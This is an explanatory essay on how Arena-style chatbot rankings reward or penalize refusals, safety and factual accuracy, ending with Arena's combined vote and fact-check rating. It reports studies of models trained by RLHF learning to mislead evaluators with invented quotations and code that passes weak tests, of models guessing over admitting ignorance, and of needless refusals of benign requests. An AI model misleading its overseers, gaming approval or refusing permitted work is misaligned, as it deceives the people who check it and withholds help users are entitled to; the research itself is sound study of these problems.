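Each model did best on its own kind of vote, but neither did worse than chance on the other. This is weaker evidence against a conflict than it looks, since each model had been trained on some votes of the other kind. The safety data also lacked the votes that would show a conflict, because Meta had left out every pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer safer answers.

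To train the chatbot, Meta used the safety score whenever a prompt had a safety tag or an answer's safety score fell below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. On Meta's own test data, the 0.15 threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe answers, and 89 percent of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Dai and colleagues treated harm as a limit. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings, with costs above zero meaning that an answer is harmful. The chatbot then had to solve

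$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. During training, the penalty for harm rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. After three rounds, human evaluators found their 7-billion-parameter chatbot both more helpful and less harmful than it had been at the start. Because the limit applies to an average, individual answers can still break it, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety. Still, a Bradley-Terry rating has no limit on harm of any kind.

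OpenAI combined helpfulness and safety differently for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for safety-related prompts that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets a reward of zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal gets a low reward, but one that offers safe alternatives can get a high reward because the helpfulness score also counts indirect help. This gives the chatbot a third option besides complying and refusing, which rarely appeared in Anthropic's 2022 data.

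Other recent work also separates the aims at some stage. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores harmful prompts for safety and harmless ones for task completion, and reports a better trade-off than with one preference score for all prompts. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a single score, but lets developers set its strictness through written instructions.

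OpenAI's results are the best evidence here that the conflict can ease. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with the new reward and one with conventional refusal training, and showed human reviewers their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the other, and judged the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. In OpenAI's automated grading, however, the new model gave slightly more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests of this kind, though those answers were probably less severe.

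OpenAI also asked the reviewers which answer they preferred overall, and they again favoured the new model. That question resembles Arena's, except that OpenAI explicitly encouraged reviewers to consider whether an answer would facilitate harm.

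## How Arena voters treat refusals

Unlike OpenAI, Arena doesn't ask its voters to consider harm, so their votes on refusals show how much they value harmlessness without being told to consider it. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured this in 49,938 Arena battles, each with a single prompt and one answer from each model. Pasch left out longer conversations because users might rephrase a request, or try to trick the model, after a refusal.

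### Five types of answer

Pasch sorted answers by whether the model declined the task and by the reason it gave. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, as when it won't explain how to hack a computer. The answer still counts as a refusal if the model offers a legal alternative. In a technical refusal, the model declines because it lacks the ability or information, as when it has no live data and won't give today's gold price. In a disclaimer, the model raises one of these concerns but then attempts the task. In one ethical disclaimer, the model said it did not encourage gambling, then gave the betting formula. Pasch called all other answers normal.

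Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model" to find refusals, then hand-labelled 3,500 answers from the battles that contained them. A small language model trained on these labels correctly labelled 88 percent of the answers in a test set, and Pasch used it to label the rest. Its errors probably make the penalty for refusing look smaller than it is, because normal answers mislabelled as refusals still win at the normal rate.

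| Type of answer | Share of answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won, and against a normal answer they won one battle in 25. An ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21, after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, what type of answer the opponent gave, and how long and relevant both answers were.

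Ethical disclaimers won 38 percent of their battles, slightly more than normal answers did, perhaps partly because they often faced outright refusals, which are easy to beat. They won 27 percent of their battles against normal answers, which is still far better than refusing.

Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length. That is a large gain, since ethical refusals win only 8 percent of the time. Refusals closer in meaning to the user's prompt did better too, but by only 1.6 points per standard deviation. Pasch concludes that users appreciate an explanation or an alternative. But longer refusals may also contain more help, and we can't tell from length alone which of these voters were rewarding.

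### The cost in rating points

Pasch's figures give a rough estimate of how much refusals lower a model's Arena rating. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores 51.5 percent and an ethical refusal scores 28.5 percent, a difference of 23 percentage points. A model that refuses 10 percent of prompts therefore loses 2.3 percentage points of win rate. When two models are evenly matched, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the model loses about 16 rating points.

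Pasch's adjusted results imply a larger penalty for refusing, 35 percent of a win, because a refusal makes a win 37 percentage points less likely and a loss 32 points more likely. These results also hold answer length constant, as Arena's style control now does, so they may be the better guide to the current ranking.

| Share of prompts refused | Rating cost, raw vote shares | Rating cost, adjusted |
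|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 3% | 5 points | 7 points |
| 10% | 16 points | 24 points |

In early 2024, an automatic filter flagged 3 percent of requests as unsafe. A model that refused only those requests would lose 5 to 7 points, about the gap between first and second place in November 2026. Refusing 10 percent of prompts would lower its rating by most of the 25-point gap between first and eighth place. Ratings are relative, so a model loses these points only if its rivals answer the requests it refuses.

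### Needless refusals or safety itself

Voters may be penalizing needless refusals, such as declining to write a harmless joke. Those are failures to help, and a ranking of helpfulness should count them against a model. But voters may also be penalizing refusals that were right, in which case models rise in the ranking for assisting harm.

Many of the refusals in Pasch's data look needless. OpenAI's moderation filter, which detects sensitive content, did not flag 70 percent of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. These included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7 percent of battles and lost 55 percent, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11 percent and lost 43 percent. When the filter flagged a prompt for illicit activity, refusals won 15 percent of battles. Pasch takes this as evidence that users accept refusals more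 readily when the request is clearly inappropriate.

The difference could also arise because two models are more likely to refuse the same prompt when it is plainly harmful, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against a normal answer. The larger share of ties on flagged prompts, 45 percent compared with 38, fits this explanation. Voters may therefore be less forgiving of justified refusals than these figures suggest.

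Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won, which suggests that voters object to justified refusals as well as needless ones. If they objected only to needless ones, justified refusals should have won most of the battles that had a winner. Some flagged prompts were probably harmless, since a filter can detect a violent theme more easily than a violent intention, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

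Voters disliked even technical refusals, which have nothing to do with safety, so much of the penalty for refusing must come from the lack of an answer. The popularity of ethical disclaimers supports this, since it suggests that voters will tolerate a moral warning if help follows. But ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones, although neither gives the user what they asked for. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals feel moralizing or patronizing. Or perhaps models decline for technical reasons mainly when a question is hard for every model, so the rival's answer is also poor.

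Some experimental evidence suggests that people pay little attention to whether a refusal is justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged chatbots that complied fully, complied in part or refused in various ways. The type of response explained 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it, while the user's intent explained 0.04 percent. Of the responses that fell short of full compliance, participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

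The best evidence that voters also punish safety itself comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which looked for recurring differences between the two answers in a battle and estimated how each one changed the win rate. The study excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. On the remaining Arena votes, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any difference found. When the researchers read the battles where this difference was strongest, they found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe answer.

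Avoiding sexual or intimate content lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. The effect did not change when Movva and colleagues removed every battle that contained an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals can't fully explain it. The effect is weaker evidence about how voters treat harm, though, because much sexual content harms nobody.

They found the opposite preference in Anthropic's 2022 data, where engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. Anthropic's instructions for the adversarial task should produce this result.

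Movva and colleagues also trained a preference model on Arena's votes and gave it a safety test. It was right 8.9 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so it must have learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 votes in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. Accuracy on the safety test rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other tests.

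Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Most of the refusals that voters voted against in Pasch's data were probably needless, but voters also tended to choose the harmful answer when a refusal was justified.

### People who have no vote

This can happen without malicious voters, because users judge the answers to their own prompts. A model that writes a convincing scam email serves the user who asked for it, and the people who will receive the email don't vote. LMArena tells visitors in *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* that it shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build "better models for people like you".

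Arena's video rankings used to include some votes from people who hadn't written the prompt, because members of its Discord community could see one another's prompts and vote on the results. When Arena moved video battles to its own site, it let only the prompt's author vote, and since March 2026 its video rankings have had a single category of votes. The Discord voters were onlookers, so their votes were at best a weak substitute for votes from third parties the videos could harm.

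Movva and colleagues counted harm to others more crudely, by reversing the votes against refusals of harmful requests and recalculating the ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These changes are much larger than the penalties estimated from Pasch's data, partly because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win instead of just removing the loss. Leaving out mathematics and coding prompts also gives refusals more weight, because models seldom have reason to refuse those prompts. The researchers decided which votes to reverse, so the new ratings are no more neutral than the old ones, but they show how much a ranking can depend on whose interests are counted.

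OpenAI's reviewers judged other people's requests, which put them closer to the position of a third party. They preferred the model trained with the new reward overall, but this doesn't show how much their position mattered, because they were also instructed to consider harm and found that model more helpful.

### Refusals and market share

Refusals may also affect which models people use and what they ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studies this by fitting a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people choose between options, to Arena data. Their model also covers whether a user makes a risky request at all. A stricter chatbot could therefore change the mix of prompts as well as lose battles.

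Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more often. Weaker open-source models can therefore win users with risky requests by answering when a better model won't. If a regulator made every model follow the same moderation policy, that advantage would disappear, and users with risky requests would choose on quality like everyone else. Kireyev and Vitorino predict that such a rule could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

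The predicted market shares are a poor forecast of sales because they come from choices between answers, which leave out price, privacy and habit. The mechanism behind them is more relevant to the ranking, because an open-source model can gain rating points whenever a stronger rival refuses, even if its own answers have not improved.

### Safe completions and newer models

All the answers in Pasch's data date from before 2025, and some developers have since changed how their models decline requests. The reward that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 is part of a method that Yuan and colleagues call "safe completions". The method trains a model to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general, non-operational guidance when the details could be dangerous, and to refuse when even that would be unsafe, with a brief reason and some alternatives.

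OpenAI's older model o3 shows why the company wanted to move away from a simple choice between answering and refusing. The model supplied the figures when a user asked, in the style of an engineering exercise, what current, battery and wiring were needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the same request began by asking how to light the charge, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when asked the first way, but it pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for buying equipment.

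Under Pasch's rules, that GPT-5 answer would still be a refusal, though a long and relevant one. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details would be closer to an ethical disclaimer. When ties count as half a win, ethical disclaimers scored 52 percent in Pasch's data and ethical refusals scored 28.5 percent, so a model that replaced refusals with disclaimers might recover most of the lost rating points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the prompts that drew disclaimers were probably milder than the ones that drew refusals.

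OpenAI's human reviewers found GPT-5, which uses safe completions, more helpful than o3 in 56 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 32 percent. They rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85 percent of o3's. GPT-5 was also a more capable model, so these gains can't all be attributed to safe completions. Arena voters may also compare a partial answer with one that complies in full, a comparison OpenAI's test wasn't designed to make.

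There is also some evidence that users now react less strongly to refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied public logs of conversations with 15 models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer a nearly identical one later. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message. Among the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven and had no clear effect in six. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 in the January 2024 version. For the later GPT-4.1 mini, the drop was close to zero.

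These changes may come from the users as much as from the models. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78 percent of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, so sending another message is not a sign of satisfaction.

Kireyev points out that Pasch's study made no causal adjustment, and this can matter. In the logs, users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjustment reduced the gap to about 3 points because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. The problem is less serious in Arena's battles, where the user compares two models' answers to the same prompt.

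Voters may penalize refusals more because they see the answers side by side. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two collections of ordinary chats, refusals were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. A person talking to one chatbot doesn't see how another would have responded, while an Arena voter may see a refusal next to another model's answer to the same request.

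Outright refusals have not disappeared. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused biology research prompts 97 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time when the prompts were benign. Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1 percent of the time. Even a difference this large could have almost no effect on Arena ratings. If one prompt in 200 were of this kind, refusing all of them would lower a model's rating by about one point. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still gave ethical reasons for refusing, in ways that shifted the blame onto the user. Such refusals resemble the kind that Arena voters liked least.

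Changes on Arena could make refusals hurt a model's ranking more or less. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from battles inside ordinary chats. These battles involve more coding and longer, harder prompts, which probably give models fewer reasons to refuse. But Arena uses these votes only when the user picks a winner, so a refusal can't count as a tie, as 41 percent of ethical refusals did in Pasch's data.

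A recent experiment suggests that users also dislike technical refusals. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers) and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants who received no refusals were slightly more satisfied overall. A model that refuses a question it can't answer may therefore lose votes to one that makes up an answer.

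## Whether voters notice false claims

A made-up answer can beat an honest "I don't know" only if the voter fails to notice that it is made up. Whether voters notice depends on the error. Any reader can tell that drinking ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for relieving stress. A wrong date, or a link that doesn't support the claim beside it, takes some effort to find. Voters can't find other errors, because doing so takes expert knowledge or because the truth comes out only later, as with the child's rash. Most experiments cover errors that voters could find with effort, since researchers can plant these and know the right answer.

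### Experts check Arena's votes

The evidence most favourable to votes comes from Arena's founders. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and others between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had Berkeley graduate students vote on them again. These experts did not know which model wrote each answer, and the researchers asked them to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine. Each battle took them three to five minutes.

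The crowd agreed with the experts 73 to 83 percent of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90 percent of the time in the Llama battles and 79 percent in the others. LMSYS attributed the disagreements among experts mostly to prompts with no single right answer. It attributed the additional disagreements between the crowd and the experts mostly to crowd voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

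These figures are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger and both the crowd and the experts usually picked it. Two judges who picked it at the same rates without reading the answers would still often agree. The table compares the actual agreement with a rough estimate of the agreement expected by chance. The estimate ignores ties.

| Judges | Llama battles: actual | By chance | GPT-3.5 battles: actual | By chance |
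|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

In the Llama battles, the crowd agreed with the first expert no more often than chance. It did better in the other comparisons, and in the GPT-3.5 battles it agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. The votes therefore seem to reflect some of what a careful check would find, but we can't tell how much of that concerns facts.

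The crowd and the experts agreed more on the order of the models than on individual votes, and both put GPT-4 Turbo first each time. But by the rating formula, the crowd's votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama 2, while the experts' votes put it 330 to 370 points ahead. A discrepancy that large between the two estimates doesn't matter much for models so far apart, but it could easily reorder models that are 20 points apart.

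### Errors that are easy to see

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether voters penalize even obvious errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, with and without planted mistakes, and corrected the results by hand. Then 377 paid crowdworkers in the United States compared pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees, whom the researchers called experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings:

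| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, but half as long | 970 | 1,029 |

The major errors were obvious. One of these answers, the source of the coffee advice, also recommended "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Yet judging by their ratings, the crowd would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors only 59 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the experts. The crowd also rated answers with major errors above correct answers half as long. The experts rated the shorter, correct answers higher, though their ratings are rough because they judged few pairs.

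The crowdworkers may have missed the errors, or noticed them and cared more about other things. To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Aji asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4 a much better judge of accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd's judgments, so the crowdworkers had probably missed many of the errors. Some may have just been clicking through the task.

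### Errors that take effort to find

A more recent test used errors that were harder to spot. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They then introduced one to three errors, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, into one answer in each pair. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys in one answer and eight in the other. Three non-expert raters called 18 percent of the pairs ties. When they chose a winner, they picked the more accurate answer 77 percent of the time.

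Across all the pairs, the raters chose the more accurate answer 63 percent of the time and the less accurate one 19 percent of the time. The two answers in each pair were similar in style, so these raters had less to distract them than Arena voters usually do. Seeing the answers side by side can also help readers notice false claims, because they can check the points where the answers disagree.

Raters in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) had the relevant background material in front of them. They preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct in 41 of 57 comparisons, or 72 percent, and called another 39 ties. Arena's voters did about as well on mathematics in Jung and colleagues' larger study.

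Even if voters are right about three times in four, accuracy has only a modest effect on a model's rating. Suppose two models are equally good except that, in an extra 10 percent of its answers, one makes errors like those Findeis and colleagues planted. If ties count as half a win, the more accurate model scores 72 percent in those battles instead of 50. That raises its overall win rate by 2.2 percentage points, which is worth about 15 rating points. With voters like Wu and Aji's crowd, it would gain about 7 rating points if each flawed answer had several major errors, and about 2 if each had a single minor one.

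The same arithmetic shows why a model might do better to guess than to admit ignorance. Pasch's vote shares imply that a model loses about 11 points if it declines 10 percent of prompts because it lacks the ability or information. If it guessed on those prompts and every guess was wrong, it would lose about 15 points at the detection rate in Findeis and colleagues' test. Guessing would therefore be better than declining if slightly more than a quarter of the guesses were right. This estimate is rough, since a wholly invented answer may be easier to spot than one with a few altered details.

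Links to sources should make errors easier to find, because voters can open the sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Arena in which the models search the web and cite what they find, using about 12,000 votes collected in the spring of 2025. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model read the cited pages and judge whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

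Voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones. The Bradley-Terry coefficients were 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones. A one-unit increase in either, on the study's standardized scale, raises the chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50 to about 57 percent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But if most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones. Anthropic's workers had also accepted broken links in 2022.

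The same study also found some evidence that voters notice accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and removed the citations that would have identified the search version. Over 544 battles, voters showed no clear preference overall, but they significantly favoured the search version when they were looking up a fact. They may have recognized the more accurate answers, or liked the precise dates and figures that a search provides.

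### Errors that voters cannot find

A voter who already believes a false claim has little reason to check it. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and tension headaches to 100 adults in Bangalore. Both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis, but one gave advice that followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended treatments that local doctors often prescribe against those guidelines, such as antibiotics for a cold.

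In at least two of the three cases, 54 percent of participants chose the advice that broke the guidelines, which is not significantly different from an even split. Participants with a university degree tended to choose the correct advice, while those without one tended to choose the incorrect advice. Only two participants gave as a reason for their choice that antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections. Several dismissed advice to rest as no treatment at all.

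Raghunath and colleagues then added a short explanation to the correct advice for another 100 people, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time 85 percent preferred the correct advice. An honest answer can therefore win over people who would not have spotted the error themselves. However, the researchers did not add an explanation to the other chatbot's advice, and a model can write a persuasive explanation for bad advice.

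Some dishonesty is even harder for voters to detect. An answer may contain a false claim that the model ran a search, or a 90 percent confidence estimate that the model has little basis for. Voters can't tell from the answer whether the model ran the search. To check the confidence estimate, they would need to know how often the model is right across many answers with that level of confidence, but they see only one answer from each model in a battle.

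### Confidence and admitted doubt

Voters who can't check a claim may judge it by its tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) showed people the record of a puzzle in which an AI followed instructions to place pieces, and asked them to judge its latest move. People who saw ordinary messages rated the AI's correctness at 78 out of 100 on average, compared with 56 among those who saw hedged messages. The AI had placed only 36 percent of the pieces correctly, so hedging brought people's beliefs closer to the truth. It also cut the share of wrong moves they accepted from 78 to 36 percent.

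Hedging made people better informed in this experiment, but it also made the AI seem less accurate, so a hedging AI would probably get fewer votes on Arena. The study can't confirm this, because different people saw each kind of message and nobody chose between them.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) links an answer's tone to the detection of its factual errors. The researchers told five language models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if they knew it very well. Paid raters marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table excludes refusals.

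| Style of answer | Raters found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' order is the reverse of the researchers'. Raters found the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. Those answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The instructions told raters to use Google or Wikipedia, so they could have found errors that they missed. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures are imprecise, but the differences between the two columns are large.

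Other raters, who gave only an overall score, liked the cautious answers least. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Arena's style control wouldn't remove the advantage of an assertive tone, because it doesn't adjust for tone.

Raters also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. People who checked for specific errors first also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Arena could probably make its votes more sensitive to accuracy by asking voters to check facts first, though voting would take longer.

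Newer studies of hedging have mixed results. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews two earlier experiments. In one, first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate, but people were less confident in the model's answer, were less willing to act on it, and did not judge the model to be more honest. In the other, players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with hedged advice. Neither experiment shows how people would treat a model that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong, because the hedges in both were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

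Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) agreed that it would help to know how confident a chatbot was in its response. But in Pasch's Arena data, answers with technical disclaimers lost more battles than they won. Users may want honest warnings in general but still prefer a particular answer without one.

### Training that makes errors harder to find

If developers train models to win approval, the errors that remain may be the ones people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary reinforcement learning and no instruction to deceive. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students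 had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

The researchers trained two versions of the passage model, one using a preference model built from Arena votes and the other using a preference model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked it.

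| | Passage, Arena votes | Passage, judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in evaluators' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After the model was trained on Arena votes, evaluators misjudged its passage answers 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the change.

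The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause.

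These were small models from 2023, and evaluators judged one answer at a time. In a battle, voters might notice the error by comparing it with a correct answer from the other model. Still, the experiment shows that the 2024 check of votes against experts may not hold for later models, because training on votes can make their errors harder to catch.

### Whether paid raters resemble Arena's voters

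Arena's voters choose their own prompts and often know the subject, whereas paid raters and students judge questions they didn't ask and may not care about. LMSYS expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, who may be unusually alert to invented facts. But Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) noted in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that nobody had studied what motivates average Arena users or how they behave.

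However, some of the evidence comes from Arena's own voters, who missed errors when casting the votes that LMSYS's experts checked, the votes on mathematics and the votes on citations. For *Search Arena*, three experts also labelled 100 sampled battles and agreed with the original voters 68 percent of the time, excluding ties.

Agreement can be low even when voters haven't missed anything. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students still agreed very little with one another. Answers to such questions may contain no error to find, so pairs with a known right answer, such as the mathematics battles, are better evidence about honesty than agreement with experts is.

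Several of the experiments also gave raters more reason to check than Arena does. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look facts up. Wen and colleagues paid twice as much for a correct judgment on the passage questions as for a wrong one, and evaluators used the full three minutes. Arena gives no such instruction or reward. Its voters probably have an advantage when they ask about their own work, but a much smaller one when they ask for a fact, since people usually ask for facts they don't know.

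## Arena's ranking that adds checked facts to votes

A ranking can account for false claims that voters miss by having them checked separately. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company first tried this on 14 July 2026, when it added a version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Until then, a false claim lowered a model's rating only if it changed somebody's vote. Arena automated the checking because manual checking is slow and because it thinks models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

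### From claims to a soft win

Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into single claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as the age of the US president or the default setting of a function in a programming library. It excludes opinions, such as whether the president is doing a good job. It also excludes lines from fiction, because a claim about an invented eight-year-old boy who loves UFOs would otherwise count as false.

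Search agents, AI models that look things up on the web, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates, adjusting them to fit a set of claims whose truth it already knows. It averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap between the two averages into a result for answer A:

$$y_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/T}}$$

Here $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$ are the average probabilities for the two answers. The temperature $T$ sets how large a gap in truth must be to count as a clear win.

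Suppose a user asks about the history of a bridge, and each answer makes five claims. The probabilities for answer A are 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88, which average 0.94. Answer B gets the opening date wrong, so its probabilities are 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.14, which average 0.78. If we set the temperature at 0.08 for this example, the gap of 0.16 gives A 0.88 of a win and B 0.12. Arena calls this a soft outcome because it splits the win between the answers, whereas a vote gives the winner all of it.

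Arena chooses the real temperature so that the factual results vary as much as the votes do. Most votes give one side the full win, so the temperature has to be low enough to turn ordinary gaps into nearly complete wins. If three votes in ten are ties, roughly the share in Pasch's data, a typical factual contest has to be scored at about 0.9 to 0.1.

Averaging lets an answer offset an error by adding safe claims. If answer B added five such claims, like the name of the river, each with a probability of 0.97, its average would rise to 0.875 and A's win would shrink to 0.69, even though B would still contain the wrong date. The average also treats all errors alike, so a wrong opening date counts against an answer as much as a wrong dose of medicine.

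### One rating from two kinds of evidence

Arena could have published a separate factuality ranking, but it fits a single set of ratings to the votes and the factual results together. The fit minimizes

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where $L_{\text{votes}}$ measures how badly the ratings predict the votes, $L_{\text{facts}}$ measures how badly they predict the factual results, and $w$ is the factuality weight, 25 percent by default. Arena also adds a small penalty for extreme ratings. Each of the two terms presumably averages over its own battles, because otherwise the millions of votes would drown out the much smaller number of fact-checks.

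In the bridge example, suppose the user voted for answer B. The combined result for A is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.88, or 0.22 of a win. A vote for A would have given 0.97, and a tie 0.60. At this weight, checked facts can raise an answer's result after a lost vote, but can never turn the loss into a win.

Over many battles, though, facts can change the models' order. When two models are close, the combined rating is roughly three quarters vote rating and one quarter fact rating, so a three-point lead on facts offsets a one-point deficit on votes. In the default ranking of November 2026, the eighth model was 25 points behind the first. To tie, it would need a 75-point lead on facts, which means winning about 61 percent of factual contests between the two.

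### Answers that make no checkable claims

Some answers, such as a poem or a refusal, contain nothing to check. Arena has four rules for combining answers with and without checkable claims.

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft win for the answer with the higher average |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
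| Neither | None, but the vote still counts |

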